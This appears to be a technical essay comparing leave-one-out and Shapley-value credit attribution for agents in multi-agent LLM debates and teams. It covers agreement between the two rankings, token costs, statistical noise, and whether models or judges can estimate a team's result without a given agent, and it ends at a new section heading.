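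The main reply is that leave-one-out misses redundancy. In Lu and colleagues' team of agents for office tasks, two agents both handled customer records and email, and adding the second brought no further gain. In the earlier debate where A and B both started with the right answer, all three agents scored 0, even though removing A and B together would lose that answer.

This is a good reason not to add up leave-one-out scores, but it doesn't show that we need every coalition, because removing agents two at a time also reveals the problem. In that debate, the team scores 1 with everyone present and 0 without A and B, so the pair is worth 1 even though each member's leave-one-out score is 0. For a team of ten, removing agents singly and in pairs requires scoring 56 teams, including the full one, each with at least eight members. The exact Shapley value uses all 1,024 coalitions. Removing pairs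 won't reveal three agents that duplicate one another, though, because one of the three always remains.

Naudot and colleagues test a compromise of this kind for parts of a prompt. Their method slides a window along the prompt and calculates Shapley values inside it while leaving everything outside in place. A window of one part gives the leave-one-out score, and a window covering the whole prompt gives the ordinary Shapley value. For sizes in between, the results depend on which parts are neighbours, so two interchangeable parts can get different scores, such as 1/2 and 1/4 in one four-part example.

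Agents in a debate have no natural neighbours, so we could use every pair instead of adjacent ones. Interchangeable agents would then get equal scores. In the example with A and B both right, A and B would each get 1/4 and C would get 0, which correctly separates the useful agents from the follower. The scores still wouldn't add up to the team's result.

In a team of three, we can't test for redundancy while staying close to the real debate. To detect that agents A and B are redundant, we have to remove both and see how C does alone. The case for leave-one-out is stronger in larger teams, where a few extra removals can catch the most likely kinds of redundancy without changing the debate much. The full Shapley value is mainly useful when small teams are realistic alternatives or when the scores must add up to a fixed total.

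The table below compares the two rules under three removal experiments, assuming exact coalition scores, a majority vote and random positions in the debate.

| Property | Rule | Vote deletion | Re-run removal | Redrawing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the scores add up to | Shapley | This debate's result minus the empty team's score | The team's average result minus the empty team's score | This debate's result minus the team's average result |
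| | Leave-one-out | No fixed total | No fixed total | No fixed total |
| Agents certain to get 0 | Both | Agents without a vote, even if they persuaded everyone | Agents that never change any team's accuracy | Agents that always write the same messages, even if these are essential |
| Agents certain to get equal scores | Both | Agents with the same final answer | Copies of the same model | Copies that wrote the same messages |
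| Scores add up across questions and metrics | Both | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two agents that could each replace the other | Shapley | Share credit | Share credit | Share credit |
| | Leave-one-out | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Smallest team to run | Shapley | None, only a recount | One agent | The full team |
| | Leave-one-out | None, only a recount | The full team minus one | The full team |

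## Do the two methods rank agents alike, and what do they cost?

Lu and colleagues calculated both scores for 16 teams of agents and found that the scores usually ranked the agents similarly. With removal, the rankings agreed least in a team with duplicate agents and no leader, a setup that resembles many debates. Leave-one-out takes less computation, but the saving is modest for a debate among three to five agents and can disappear if both scores have to be equally precise.

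### Sixteen teams and four ways to change an agent

The latest version of the study uses four benchmarks, each with its own team of GPT-5.4 workers.

| Benchmark | Task | Workers | How the workers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | Crafting items in a text version of Minecraft | 5 | Different tools, and only one worker can declare a task impossible |
| WorkBench | Office tasks such as scheduling and email | 5 | Three specialists and two identical agents for customer records and email |
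| BrowseComp-Plus | Research questions with a fixed set of documents | 4 | Same tools, different instructions |
| LiveCodeBench | Programming problems | 4 | Only the coder can edit the program |

Each team worked in four layouts:

- Independent: the workers do not communicate, and the team takes the majority or consensus answer.
- Decentralised: the workers share their findings after each round, for up to three rounds, and stop early if 70% agree.
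- Centralised: an extra agent, the orchestrator, assigns subtasks and writes the final answer. Workers hear only from the orchestrator.
- Hybrid: the team has an orchestrator, and the workers also see one another's findings.

The decentralised layout is the closest to debate, since every worker reads what the others found and nobody is in charge.

Lu and colleagues used four interventions. They removed an agent and ran the task again (re-run removal, which they call agent ablation), replaced its model with GPT-OSS-120B, rewrote its prompt to improve it, or asked another model to estimate how the team would do without it. They scored every coalition under each intervention, so they could calculate Shapley values without sampling coalitions. The coalition scores are still noisy because each averages only three runs through a set of tasks.

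The study also calculates the Owen and Myerson values. In the decentralised layout, both equal the Shapley value, because there is no orchestrator to put in a separate group and every pair of workers is linked. For debate-like setups, the study therefore in effect compares only leave-one-out scores and Shapley values.

### How closely the rankings agree

The study compares rankings using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, around 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for reversed ones. The table shows the correlation between the leave-one-out and Shapley rankings, averaged over the layouts.

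| Benchmark | Removal | Model replacement | Prompt rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanCraft | 0.86 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| WorkBench | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Average | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

The correlations behind these averages vary widely between layouts and benchmarks. In the decentralised layout, the correlation for removal was 0.89 on PlanCraft and 0.95 on LiveCodeBench, but only 0.10 on WorkBench. WorkBench's independent team also had a low correlation, at 0.50, while its centralised team reached 0.90. The decentralised WorkBench team's correlations were also low for the other interventions, at 0.31 for model replacement and 0.45 for prompt rewriting.

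With such short lists, a single team's correlation is weak evidence, and the pattern across teams matters more. With five agents, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.9, and two random orders would correlate at 0.9 or more about 4% of the time. With four agents, the same swap lowers it to 0.8, and two random orders would correlate at 0.8 or more 17% of the time.

Some of the disagreement is also noise. When Lu and colleagues repeated the PlanCraft removals, the new coalition scores had rank correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86 with the old ones. These figures compare rankings of coalitions rather than agents, but they suggest that applying the same rule twice would often rank the agents slightly differently.

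The results were similar when the researchers repeated three of the benchmarks with other models, though average agreement was a little lower, at 0.75 for removal, 0.57 for model replacement and 0.62 for prompt rewriting. The two rules picked the same top agent in 39 of 47 settings. Agreement was again much higher in teams with an orchestrator. When agents were removed, or when a judge estimated the effect of removing them, the average correlation was 0.95 in these teams and 0.67 in teams without one. On WorkBench, the correlation for removal in decentralised teams was again 0.10, this time with DeepSeek-V4-Flash agents.

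### Indispensable agents and duplicates

The two rules probably agree so well on teams with an orchestrator because an agent that the team can't work without is easy to identify with either rule. The orchestrator had the highest Shapley value for removal in every centralised and hybrid team, ranging from 16 to 34 percentage points. On LiveCodeBench, the coder got 62 points in the independent layout and 64 in the decentralised one.

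When one agent is essential, the two methods can also rank the other agents alike. Suppose a coder solves 50% of problems alone, the other agents solve none without the coder, and three helpers add 6, 4 and 2 percentage points whenever the coder is present. Leave-one-out gives the coder 62 points and the helpers 6, 4 and 2. The Shapley value splits each helper's gain equally between the helper and the coder, so the coder gets 56 and the helpers get 3, 2 and 1, which is the same order.

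Duplicates have the opposite effect. Suppose three specialists each solve a different 5% of tasks, and two generalists both solve the same other 20%. The whole team solves 35%. Leave-one-out gives each specialist 5 points and each generalist 0, while the Shapley value gives each specialist 5 and each generalist 10. The two methods therefore rank the agents in opposite order, with a correlation of −1.

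That invented team resembles the WorkBench team, which had two identical agents. In the centralised and hybrid layouts, the orchestrator could give the identical agents different subtasks. In the independent and decentralised layouts, they were redundant, and the rankings agreed least. Lu and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the WorkBench team's performance levelled off as it grew, which made the workers' contributions hard to tell apart. Redundancy and noise could both have reduced the agreement, and the published correlations can't separate their effects.

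An earlier workshop paper with a similar title, *Agent That Matters*, found that leave-one-out was a reliable proxy for both the Shapley and Banzhaf values. It studied MetaGPT, a system that organises agents like the staff of a software company, on two sets of Python problems. The Product Manager was a dominant veto player, meaning that the team could not succeed without it, and the QA Engineer had little effect or a slightly harmful one. We would expect the methods to agree closely on a team like this, so the result is only weak evidence about debates, where no agent has a veto.

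The Product Manager's importance also depended on the intervention. An earlier version of Lu and colleagues' paper examined MetaGPT by replacing models instead of removing agents. Although the team needed a Product Manager, it solved more problems when an open-weight coding model played that role instead of GPT-4o-mini, so the Product Manager's leave-one-out score was −22 points.

### Acting on either ranking

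A disagreement between rankings matters only if it leads to worse decisions. To test whether it does, Lu and colleagues changed one agent, then two, and so on until they had changed the whole team. They started with the agent whose change looked most promising, which for removal is the agent with the least credit. They then averaged the success rate over all these stages, including the unchanged team.

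Following leave-one-out scores instead of Shapley values lowered this average, typically 38%, by only 0.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.6). The largest loss in any setting was 4.0 points. The choice of intervention and layout had a much larger effect, with the average ranging from 26% to 49% within a single benchmark.

This measure isn't very sensitive to the ranking, however. All rankings start with the same full team and end with the same fully changed one, so only the stages in between can differ. The invented team of specialists and generalists shows how much this can hide:

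| Agents removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out order (%) | 35 | 35 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 16.7 |
| Shapley order (%) | 35 | 30 | 25 | 20 | 20 | 0 | 21.7 |

Completely reversing the ranking loses 5 points here, so a gap of 4.0 points in a real team could reflect a serious disagreement. The average gap is tiny, though, which suggests that such cases were rare.

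The table also shows that the better rule depends on how many agents we remove. If we remove only one, leave-one-out does at least as well as Shapley, apart from sampling error, because the agent with the lowest leave-one-out score is by definition the one whose removal leaves the team with the highest success rate. Leave-one-out does worse when we remove two agents, because it doesn't account for the second generalist becoming valuable once the first is gone.

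Even when the two methods rank agents similarly, they can lead to very different conclusions about whether to remove any agent. Of the 80 Shapley values for removal, only 7 indicated that a team would do better without the agent, and never by more than 1.7 points. Yet removing the agent that leave-one-out ranked lowest preserved or improved success in 12 of the 16 teams. The largest gains were 8 points for the decentralised WorkBench team and 6 points on LiveCodeBench. Some of these gains may be luck, since picking the best of several noisy results favours a lucky one. The two findings are compatible because an agent can be useful in small teams, which raises its Shapley value, and still be unnecessary in the full team.

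### The choice of intervention matters more

Lu and colleagues found that orchestrators, which had seemed very important when removed, seemed ordinary when their models were replaced. The Shapley values for replacing an orchestrator's model ranged from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 3. Overall, 46% of the values for model replacement were positive, meaning the substitute did better on average. The median effect, ignoring sign, was 1.2 points, compared with 2.6 for removal.

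These results depend on the substitute. In a separate PlanCraft experiment with five substitutes, the leave-one-out rankings varied with the substitute, especially near the bottom. The smallest substitute, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it was much like removing the agent.

Prompt rewriting again picked out different agents. The LiveCodeBench coder, which was essential when agents were removed, gained only 2 to 3 points from a better prompt, while the WorkBench analytics and calendar agents gained more. An agent can be crucial to the team but have little room to improve because it already does its job well.

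Lu and colleagues used this difference to test an existing method for choosing which prompts to rewrite. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates each agent's Shapley value under removal and rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest value. Lu and colleagues instead ranked agents by leave-one-out scores that measured how much rewriting each agent's prompt improved the team. Choosing prompts this way beat HiveMind's choice by 2 to 6 points on every benchmark, averaged over rewriting one, two or three prompts.

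The difference was greatest on WorkBench. Rewriting one agent's prompt raised success by 11 points when the researchers chose the agent by the effect of its new prompt, and by 4 points when they chose it by its Shapley value under removal. Rewriting two prompts raised success by 15 points, compared with 18 for rewriting them all.

The Shapley value for prompt rewriting did no better than leave-one-out. Their average success rates were within a point of each other, and leave-one-out used a quarter to a sixth of the tokens. Leave-one-out scores for prompt rewriting also worked better than Shapley values that measured a different change. A practical drawback of scoring rewrites is that someone has to write a new prompt for every agent before finding out which ones are worth using.

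### What these teams can't tell us about debate

Most of the workers in these experiments had different jobs and tools. On PlanCraft, the Recipe Scout could look up recipes but couldn't craft anything. Much of its score therefore reflects its permissions. In a standard debate, every agent can attempt the whole question, and the agents are often copies of the same model. They differ less and are more likely to duplicate each other's work, so I expect the two rankings to agree less in debates than the averages above suggest.

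BrowseComp-Plus comes closest to a debate in this respect, because all four workers had the same tools. In its decentralised layout, the workers' Shapley values for removal were almost equal, scoring 0.986 on a measure of evenness where 1 means identical. The corresponding LiveCodeBench team scored 0.148, because the coder had most of the credit. When agents are nearly equal, a ranking can depend on very small differences, so high or low agreement between two rankings is weak evidence about either rule.

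The agents also shared a different kind of information from what debaters share. A worker that finds the right document or recipe gives its teammates something they can use directly. In a debate about a maths problem, an agent shares an answer and an argument, which may lead a teammate that was already right to abandon its answer. The success rates in Lu and colleagues' study include any such effects but don't show how often they happened. A direct test would calculate both scores for ordinary debates on questions with known answers, using some teams with identical models and some without.

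### The cost in tokens

Cui and colleagues give a formula for the number of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) in one debate. For m agents, T rounds, a question of Q tokens and replies of R tokens each:

tokens = m × (Q + R(m − 1)(T − 1) + RT)

Each agent reads the question once, reads the other agents' latest replies in every round after the first, and writes one reply per round. If the question is 200 tokens long and each reply is 300, a three-round debate among five agents uses 5 × (200 + 2,400 + 900) = 17,500 tokens.

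Leave-one-out needs that debate and five debates with four agents each. The exact Shapley value needs every coalition:

| Team size | Number of coalitions | Tokens per debate | Total tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1,100 | 5,500 |
| 2 | 10 | 3,400 | 34,000 |
| 3 | 10 | 6,900 | 69,000 |
| 4 | 5 | 11,600 | 58,000 |
| 5 | 1 | 17,500 | 17,500 |

Leave-one-out needs only the debates in the last two rows, which use 75,500 tokens in total. Shapley needs every debate in the table, for a total of 184,000 tokens. That is only 2.4 times as many tokens for 31 debates instead of 6, because debates with few agents use fewer tokens.

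The gap depends heavily on the number of agents:

| Agents | All leave-one-out scores | Exact Shapley values | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17,100 | 20,400 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 75,500 | 184,000 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 596,000 | 19,456,000 | 33 |

For three agents, there is little financial reason to avoid the Shapley value. For ten, there is a strong one, since each additional agent more than doubles the cost. (These figures are probably too low in practice. Many systems send the question and the agent's own earlier replies again in every round, and reasoning models often write far more than 300 tokens.)

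Lu and colleagues measured similar savings. For removal, Shapley used 2.2 to 3.3 times as many tokens as leave-one-out. On BrowseComp-Plus, the most expensive benchmark, one run through all four layouts cost $1,857 with leave-one-out and $4,165 with Shapley.

Leave-one-out saved more when the intervention kept every agent in place, because there were then no small teams that used fewer tokens. The largest saving was for model replacement on WorkBench, where leave-one-out used 11.9 times fewer tokens than Shapley values. It cost only 5.3 times less, presumably because many of the extra tokens for Shapley values came from the cheaper substitute model.

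### Separating an agent's effect from noise

The totals above pay for one run of each coalition, on one question. That isn't nearly enough to measure a small effect. Suppose a team gets about 80% of questions right, and we want to know whether removing an agent changes this by 5 points. If we run each team m times, independently, the standard error of the difference is

√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / m)

For a 5-point difference to equal two standard errors, the standard error must be 2.5 points, which requires m = 512, or about 500 runs per team. All five leave-one-out scores together then take about 38 million tokens. Even with that many runs, a real 5-point effect would pass the two-standard-error test only about half the time, because the measured difference is as likely to fall below 5 points as above it. Detecting the effect 80% of the time would take about 1,000 runs per team.

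Cui and colleagues' debates show how much this can matter. They ran a team of four GPT-3.5 agents and one much weaker Baichuan2-7B agent on 200 school maths problems. Three copies of Baichuan2-7B got 32% right on their own. The full team scored 84.2%, which fell to 79.7% without one of the GPT-3.5 agents and to 80.2% without the weak agent. The leave-one-out scores were therefore 4.5 points for a strong agent and 4.0 for the weak one, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 200 problems.

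The same smaller teams appear elsewhere in the experiments as full teams, which gives a second measurement of each:

| Team | Accuracy after a removal (%) | Accuracy as a full team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Four GPT-3.5 agents | 80.2 | 82.9 |
| Three GPT-3.5 agents and the weak agent | 79.7 | 81.5 |

With the second set of measurements, the strong agent's leave-one-out score would be 2.7 instead of 4.5, and the weak agent's would be 1.3 instead of 4.0. Neither set is more correct. Anyone planning to drop or reward an agent based on a few points should probably repeat the comparison first.

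Testing both teams on the same questions reduces the number of questions needed, because differences in difficulty between questions cancel out. The number needed then depends mainly on how often exactly one team is right. If that happens on 15% of questions, about 240 questions, instead of 512, are enough to make a 5-point difference equal two standard errors.

Noise also affects which method needs fewer tokens. A leave-one-out score is the difference between two measurements and contains the full error of both. A Shapley value averages many differences, so some of the errors cancel out. With five agents and equally noisy coalitions, about 45 runs of each coalition bring the standard error of a Shapley value down to 2.5 points. That takes about 8.3 million tokens, less than a quarter of what leave-one-out needs for the same precision. Small teams with accuracy near 50% would be noisier,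 but fewer than 70 runs of each coalition would still be enough.

This doesn't mean we can find an agent's leave-one-out score with fewer tokens by computing its Shapley value. Much of the Shapley value's precision comes from debates between one, two or three agents, which don't measure the effect of removing an agent from the full team. To measure that effect for a single agent, we need only run the full team and the team without that agent, which takes about 15 million tokens at 500 runs each. But if we do want Shapley values, comparing the tokens used in one run of each coalition overstates how many they require.

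### Sampling the joining orders

Permutation sampling is the usual way to estimate Shapley values for larger teams. It averages each agent's contribution over a random sample of joining orders instead of all of them. For each sampled order, it runs the first agent alone, then the first two together, and so on up to the full team. On average, the estimate equals the true Shapley value.

Sampling orders isn't worthwhile for a team of five. One order takes 40,500 tokens, and five orders take more than running every coalition once. With ten agents, one order takes 258,500 tokens, and running every coalition once uses as many tokens as 75 orders. With 20 agents, running every coalition would take about 71 billion tokens, while 500 orders would take 0.9 billion.

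Sampling orders adds a new source of error. If an agent contributes much more when it joins early than when it joins late, a few unlucky orders could badly distort its score. One way to use a limited budget is to draw a new order for each question. The estimate is still right on average, and both kinds of error shrink as the number of questions grows.

### Reusing parts of a debate

Avoiding repeated steps also saves money. Xia and colleagues' method, DAG-Shapley, does this for a team of seven agents that trades stocks. Three analysts study the market, three other agents read their reports and argue for an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral outlook, and a trader makes the decision. "DAG" stands for directed acyclic graph, a network in which information flows one way without looping back.

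The method first discards coalitions that can't produce a decision. A coalition needs the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent to produce one. There are seven ways to choose at least one analyst and seven ways to choose at least one outlook agent, so only 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 coalitions remain. The rest get a score of 0, which reduces the number of model runs from 448 to 217.

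It then reuses outputs. The three analysts work only from market data, so each runs just once. The three outlook agents each run once for each of the seven groups of analysts, which makes 21 calls, and the trader runs once for each of the 49 working teams. The total is 3 + 21 + 49 = 73 calls, 84% fewer than the original 448.

Discarding invalid coalitions barely reduces the number to evaluate in a debate, because only the empty coalition cannot produce an answer. With five agents, 31 of the 32 coalitions remain. Treating small teams as invalid and scoring them 0 would leave fewer to evaluate, but those teams can answer questions, so their scores would be wrong.

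Reusing answers is more promising, at least for the first round, because an agent's first answer doesn't depend on its coalition. Running every coalition of five agents from scratch produces 80 first answers, but only 5 are needed. At 500 tokens per answer, reuse cuts the tokens needed for exact Shapley values from 184,000 to 146,500, or 20%, and for leave-one-out scores from 75,500 to 65,500, or 13%.

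Answers from later rounds can't be reused this way. If agent A reads only B's answer in one coalition, and both B's and C's answers in another, its prompts differ and it must be run separately for each. When agents speak in turn, even the first round is only partly reusable, because every agent after the first speaker has read an earlier message.

Xia and colleagues' method also assumes that an agent always gives the same output for the same input. Hao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's outputs can vary for the same input even at the setting meant to minimise randomness. If every run reused the same first answers, one lucky guess by A would raise the score of every coalition containing A, and running more debates would not correct it. Drawing new first answers for each run, and sharing them only among that run's coalitions, avoids this problem and keeps the full token saving.

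## Can a model estimate what would have happened without an agent?

In introspective removal, we ask a model to estimate how a debate would have gone without an agent, instead of re-running the debate without that agent. This takes far less compute than real removal. In the tests so far, models often ranked teams in roughly the right order, but their estimates of how well a given team would do were unreliable. The estimates also seem to miss much of what teammates gained from an agent, which is often what we want to measure.

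### Asking the debaters to disregard one agent

Cui and colleagues' method, IntrospecLOO, adds one round to a finished debate. To score agent A, it asks every other agent to rethink the question while disregarding A's response, then takes a majority vote of the updated answers. It estimates A's leave-one-out score as the full team's accuracy minus the accuracy of this new vote.

With m agents, T rounds and replies of R tokens, a re-run without one agent uses as many tokens as a debate among m − 1 agents. By the formula given earlier, this number grows in proportion to RTm². Introspection uses (m − 1)(C + R) tokens, where C is the length in tokens of the instruction to disregard an agent, and this number grows only in proportion to Rm. In the earlier example of a three-round debate among five agents, a re-run uses 11,600 tokens, and introspection with a 50-token instruction uses 1,400.

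These formulas count each piece of text only when an agent first reads or writes it. If every call sends the whole conversation again, the re-run takes 20,400 tokens and introspection takes 15,400, because each agent rereads the whole debate before answering. The real saving therefore depends on how much the provider charges for repeated text.

Cui and colleagues tested the method on 200 school maths problems from GSM8K, 200 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and 100 biographies of computer scientists. The strong agents were copies of GPT-3.5-turbo-0613 and the weak ones were copies of Baichuan2-7B-Chat. Both models date from 2023, so the results may not hold for current ones. The table shows what happened when one strong agent left a team of strong agents and one weak one.

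| Benchmark | Agents | Full team (%) | Re-run without the agent (%) | Introspection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 3 | 76.1 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| GSM8K | 4 | 81.5 | 77.9 | 79.3 |
| GSM8K | 5 | 84.2 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
| MMLU | 3 | 66.7 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| MMLU | 4 | 67.1 | 62.2 | 62.2 |
| MMLU | 5 | 65.3 | 64.9 | 66.7 |
| Biographies | 3 | 59.5 | 46.8 | 55.9 |
| Biographies | 4 | 62.2 | 56.8 | 60.4 |
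| Biographies | 5 | 59.5 | 64.0 | 57.7 |

Introspection and the re-run agree exactly for four agents on MMLU but disagree on the direction for three agents on GSM8K. There, the re-run gives the strong agent a leave-one-out score of 0.4 points, while introspection gives it −5.0, which implies the team would do better without it. Introspection also gets the direction wrong for five agents on MMLU and on biographies.

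The GSM8K reversal is due to one agent. With one strong and one weak agent left, the team's score equals the strong agent's own score under both methods, so ties seem to have always been decided in that agent's favor. The strong agent scored 78.8% in the full debate, 75.7% in the re-run and 81.1% when it tried to disregard its former teammate. It may have kept what it had learned from that teammate and also benefited from reconsidering the problem.

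Introspection did better when the weak agent was removed, estimating a change in accuracy in the same direction as the re-run in eight of nine cases. Across GSM8K and MMLU, its estimates differed from the re-run's accuracy by 2.1 points on average. Assuming that removal changes nothing would have given an average error of 3.3 points, so introspection provides some information. Noise could explain much of the remaining error, since direct runs of the same team differ by 0.5 to 4.5 points between parts of these experiments. The biography results are much less reliable, since a team of three GPT-3.5 agents scored 70.3% in one part of the experiments and 56.9% in another.

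The most revealing case is a GSM8K team with one strong agent and three weak ones:

| | Full debate (%) | Re-run without the strong agent (%) | Introspection (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average weak agent | 48.5 | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Team | 56.8 | 32.0 | 46.8 |

Debating with the strong agent raised the weak agents' accuracy by about 16 points. When the weak agents tried to disregard that agent, they lost only about 2 of those points. The strong agent therefore gets 10.0 points of credit under introspection instead of 24.8, and most of those 10 points probably come from removing its vote.

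One problem with IntrospecLOO's design is that it makes three changes at once. It drops an agent's vote, gives the other agents an extra turn, and asks them to disregard the dropped agent. With two strong and two weak agents on MMLU, leaving out a strong one lowered accuracy from 59.0% to 32.4% in the re-run and to 31.5% under introspection. Deleting the strong agent's vote might have produced much the same drop without the extra turn, because the two weak agents would then outnumber the remaining strong one. Cui and colleagues don't report results for vote deletion alone, or for an extra round that asks agents to rethink without disregarding anyone. The second control matters because models often change their answers on a second look, as Hao and colleagues found.

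One of the published transcripts shows how an extra turn can go wrong. The question asks for the probability that four white and four black balls, drawn one at a time, alternate in colour (1/35, option D). By the end of the debate, the agent Bob had correctly chosen D and credited Alex's solution. When the next prompt asked Bob to disregard David, Bob switched to 1/8 and credited Chris, even though Chris's last two answers had both been D. This switch does not seem to measure David's influence.

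### What the Bland–Altman plots can establish

Cui and colleagues also use Bland–Altman plots, a standard way to compare two methods of measurement. Each point shows the difference between the two methods' results, plotted against their average. Two lines, called the limits of agreement, lie 1.96 standard deviations above and below the mean difference. The points lie between these lines, which Cui and colleagues treat as confirmation that the methods are consistent.

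This doesn't follow, because the limits are calculated from the same differences. If the two methods disagreed ten times as much, the limits would be ten times as far apart, and just as many points would lie between them.

The width of the limits is more informative. For the nine teams in the first table, introspection's accuracy estimate is on average 1.6 points higher than the re-run's, with limits of −7.6 and +10.8. All nine teams lie within these limits, including the three where introspection got the direction wrong. But the re-run leave-one-out scores range only from −4.5 to 12.7 points, so errors of this size could easily change which agents look useful. To show that introspection can replace a re-run, one would have to choose an acceptable error, perhaps 2 points, and check that the limits are narrower than that.

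### Asking an outside judge to predict success

Lu and colleagues tested a different kind of introspective removal. A separate model, the judge, reads the task and every agent's transcript, with labels marking which agents to ignore. It then predicts whether the remaining agents would succeed.

The judge's task is harder in one respect than that of Cui and colleagues' debaters. A debater only has to answer again, and the researchers check the answer. The judge has to predict what the smaller team would do and also assess whether that would be good enough. It could ignore the missing agent perfectly and still be wrong by mistaking bad work for good. Lu and colleagues' results are therefore only indirect evidence about IntrospecLOO.

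The researchers compared the judge's predictions with the results of real removals for every coalition. The table gives R² and Spearman's rank correlation for PlanCraft, the Minecraft crafting benchmark. R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than giving every coalition the true average, and negative for anything worse.

| Layout | Measure | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5-mini | GPT-5.4 |
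|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | R² | −1.05 | −0.77 | 0.38 | −17.90 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.47 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.18 |
| Decentralised | R² | −2.03 | −1.12 | 0.78 | −10.21 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.52 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Centralised | R² | −11.93 | −21.46 | −15.61 | −39.48 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Hybrid | R² | −0.99 | −2.16 | −2.16 | −7.79 |
| | Rank correlation | 0.14 | 0.01 | −0.08 | −0.06 |

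In the decentralised layout, which is the closest to debate, GPT-5-mini did fairly well. GPT-5.4, a stronger model, had squared errors about 11 times as large as those from guessing the average every time. It also had a lower R² than GPT-5-mini in the other three layouts. GPT-5.4 sometimes did better on other benchmarks, so the stronger judge was not consistently better or worse.

On individual PlanCraft tasks, the judges' predictions differed from the real outcome in 30% to 52% of cases, mostly because they predicted success for teams that failed. This optimism explains how a judge can have a good rank correlation but a very low R². If it adds 40 points to every coalition's success rate, the order stays the same. A constant error would also cancel out when we subtract one coalition's score from another's, so a low R² alone doesn't rule out using the judge for credit. But the errors varied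 between coalitions, so the typical Shapley value based on the judge's predictions was nearly twice as large as the one based on real removals, at 4.8 points against 2.6.

Rank correlations in the decentralised layout ranged from 0.52 to 0.84 across the four benchmarks. These are respectable, given that repeating the real removals on PlanCraft gave correlations of only 0.76 to 0.86. The judge may therefore be good enough to roughly rank possible teams.

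The judge did worse at choosing which agent to drop. Removing the agent picked by its scores lowered success in 11 of 16 teams, compared with 4 when the choice was based on real leave-one-out scores.

Lu and colleagues also tried three common ways to improve a judge, using GPT-5-mini on PlanCraft: giving it a detailed rubric, having it criticise and revise its prediction, and taking a majority vote of three predictions. All three did worse than the plain prompt in the decentralised layout. The majority vote improved the rank correlation in the other layouts, but it took three times as many model calls, and its R² was still negative in the centralised and hybrid layouts.

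The judge is useful because it costs far less than actually removing agents. For leave-one-out scores on BrowseComp-Plus, the research benchmark, one run through all four layouts cost $4.66 with the judge and $1,857 with real removals.

### Why an instruction to disregard may fail

Part of the problem would remain even if models followed instructions perfectly, because A's ideas survive in the other agents' replies, as they do with message deletion. In the debate where only A starts out right and convinces B and C, those two could ignore everything A wrote and still find the right answer in each other's latest replies. Introspection would then give A a score of 0, whereas re-running the debate without A gives it 1.

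To match a re-run, B would have to work out what it and C would have written if A had never spoken. In a debate with several rounds, that means simulating most of the conversation.

Lu and colleagues' results on LiveCodeBench, where every team without the coder fails, fit this explanation. When agents worked separately, the judges estimated these teams' success rate at 0% to 10%. When agents communicated, the estimates were much higher, perhaps because the other agents' transcripts now reflected the coder's work. But communication also makes transcripts longer and more complicated, which could also explain the higher estimates.

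Models also appear to struggle to ignore information even when nobody has repeated it. In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan. Some versions mentioned the person's race and gender and others left them out, so the researchers could compare a model that tried to ignore these details with the same model when it had never seen them. The table shows the average distance between the two in log-odds of answering yes.

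| Prompt that mentions race and gender | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No further instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Estimate the answer you would give if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Answer only from a redacted copy that follows the original | 3.81 | 7.25 |

Every instruction moved the models further from their truly blind answers, even though some instructions reduced the average bias for or against particular groups. The request to estimate what the model would have said without the information did worst, and it is also the closest to introspective removal. Sending the redacted question to a fresh copy of the model and showing that copy's answer to the first copy did work. The equivalent in a debate is to give fresh copies a transcript that A never influenced, which requires a re-run.

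Ding (2026), in *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, offers a possible mechanism. When a text stated a value and then corrected it, the old value continued to affect later predictions in eight of nine models. In most of them, this effect came through the model's internal representations of the text that followed the original statement. If the same happens in debates, A's message could affect how a model represents everything that follows it, so ignoring the message itself would not be enough to remove its effect.

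Models follow some misleading cues and ignore others. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites one experiment in which judges drifted toward earlier scores even when told to disregard them, and another in which judges often ignored a wrong reference answer. How well a debater can disregard a teammate probably depends on the task and on what the teammate said.

A stricter approach is to block the model's access to the message. Batra and colleagues did this by cutting the attention links through which a model reads other agents' messages. This removed nearly all of the messages' measured influence in Llama and Gemma. About a fifth remained in Qwen3.5-9B, which also carries information forward through layers without these links. Even a complete block wouldn't remove a message's influence once an agent has repeated the idea in its own reply.

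None of these experiments tested whether debaters can disregard a teammate. The weak agents in Cui and colleagues' maths debates kept almost everything they had gained from the strong one, but we don't know why. They may have failed to ignore its messages, or ignored them and found the same solution in everyone else's replies. An agent may also be unable to tell which teammate each of its current ideas came from, though this is untested.

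Training might help models make this estimate. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) found no clear evidence that models have special insight into their own linguistic knowledge when researchers simply ask them. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) had more success after training models to predict how they would behave in altered situations. Someone could train debaters the same way, but would need many real re-runs of debates as training examples.

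### Asking a judge for contributions directly

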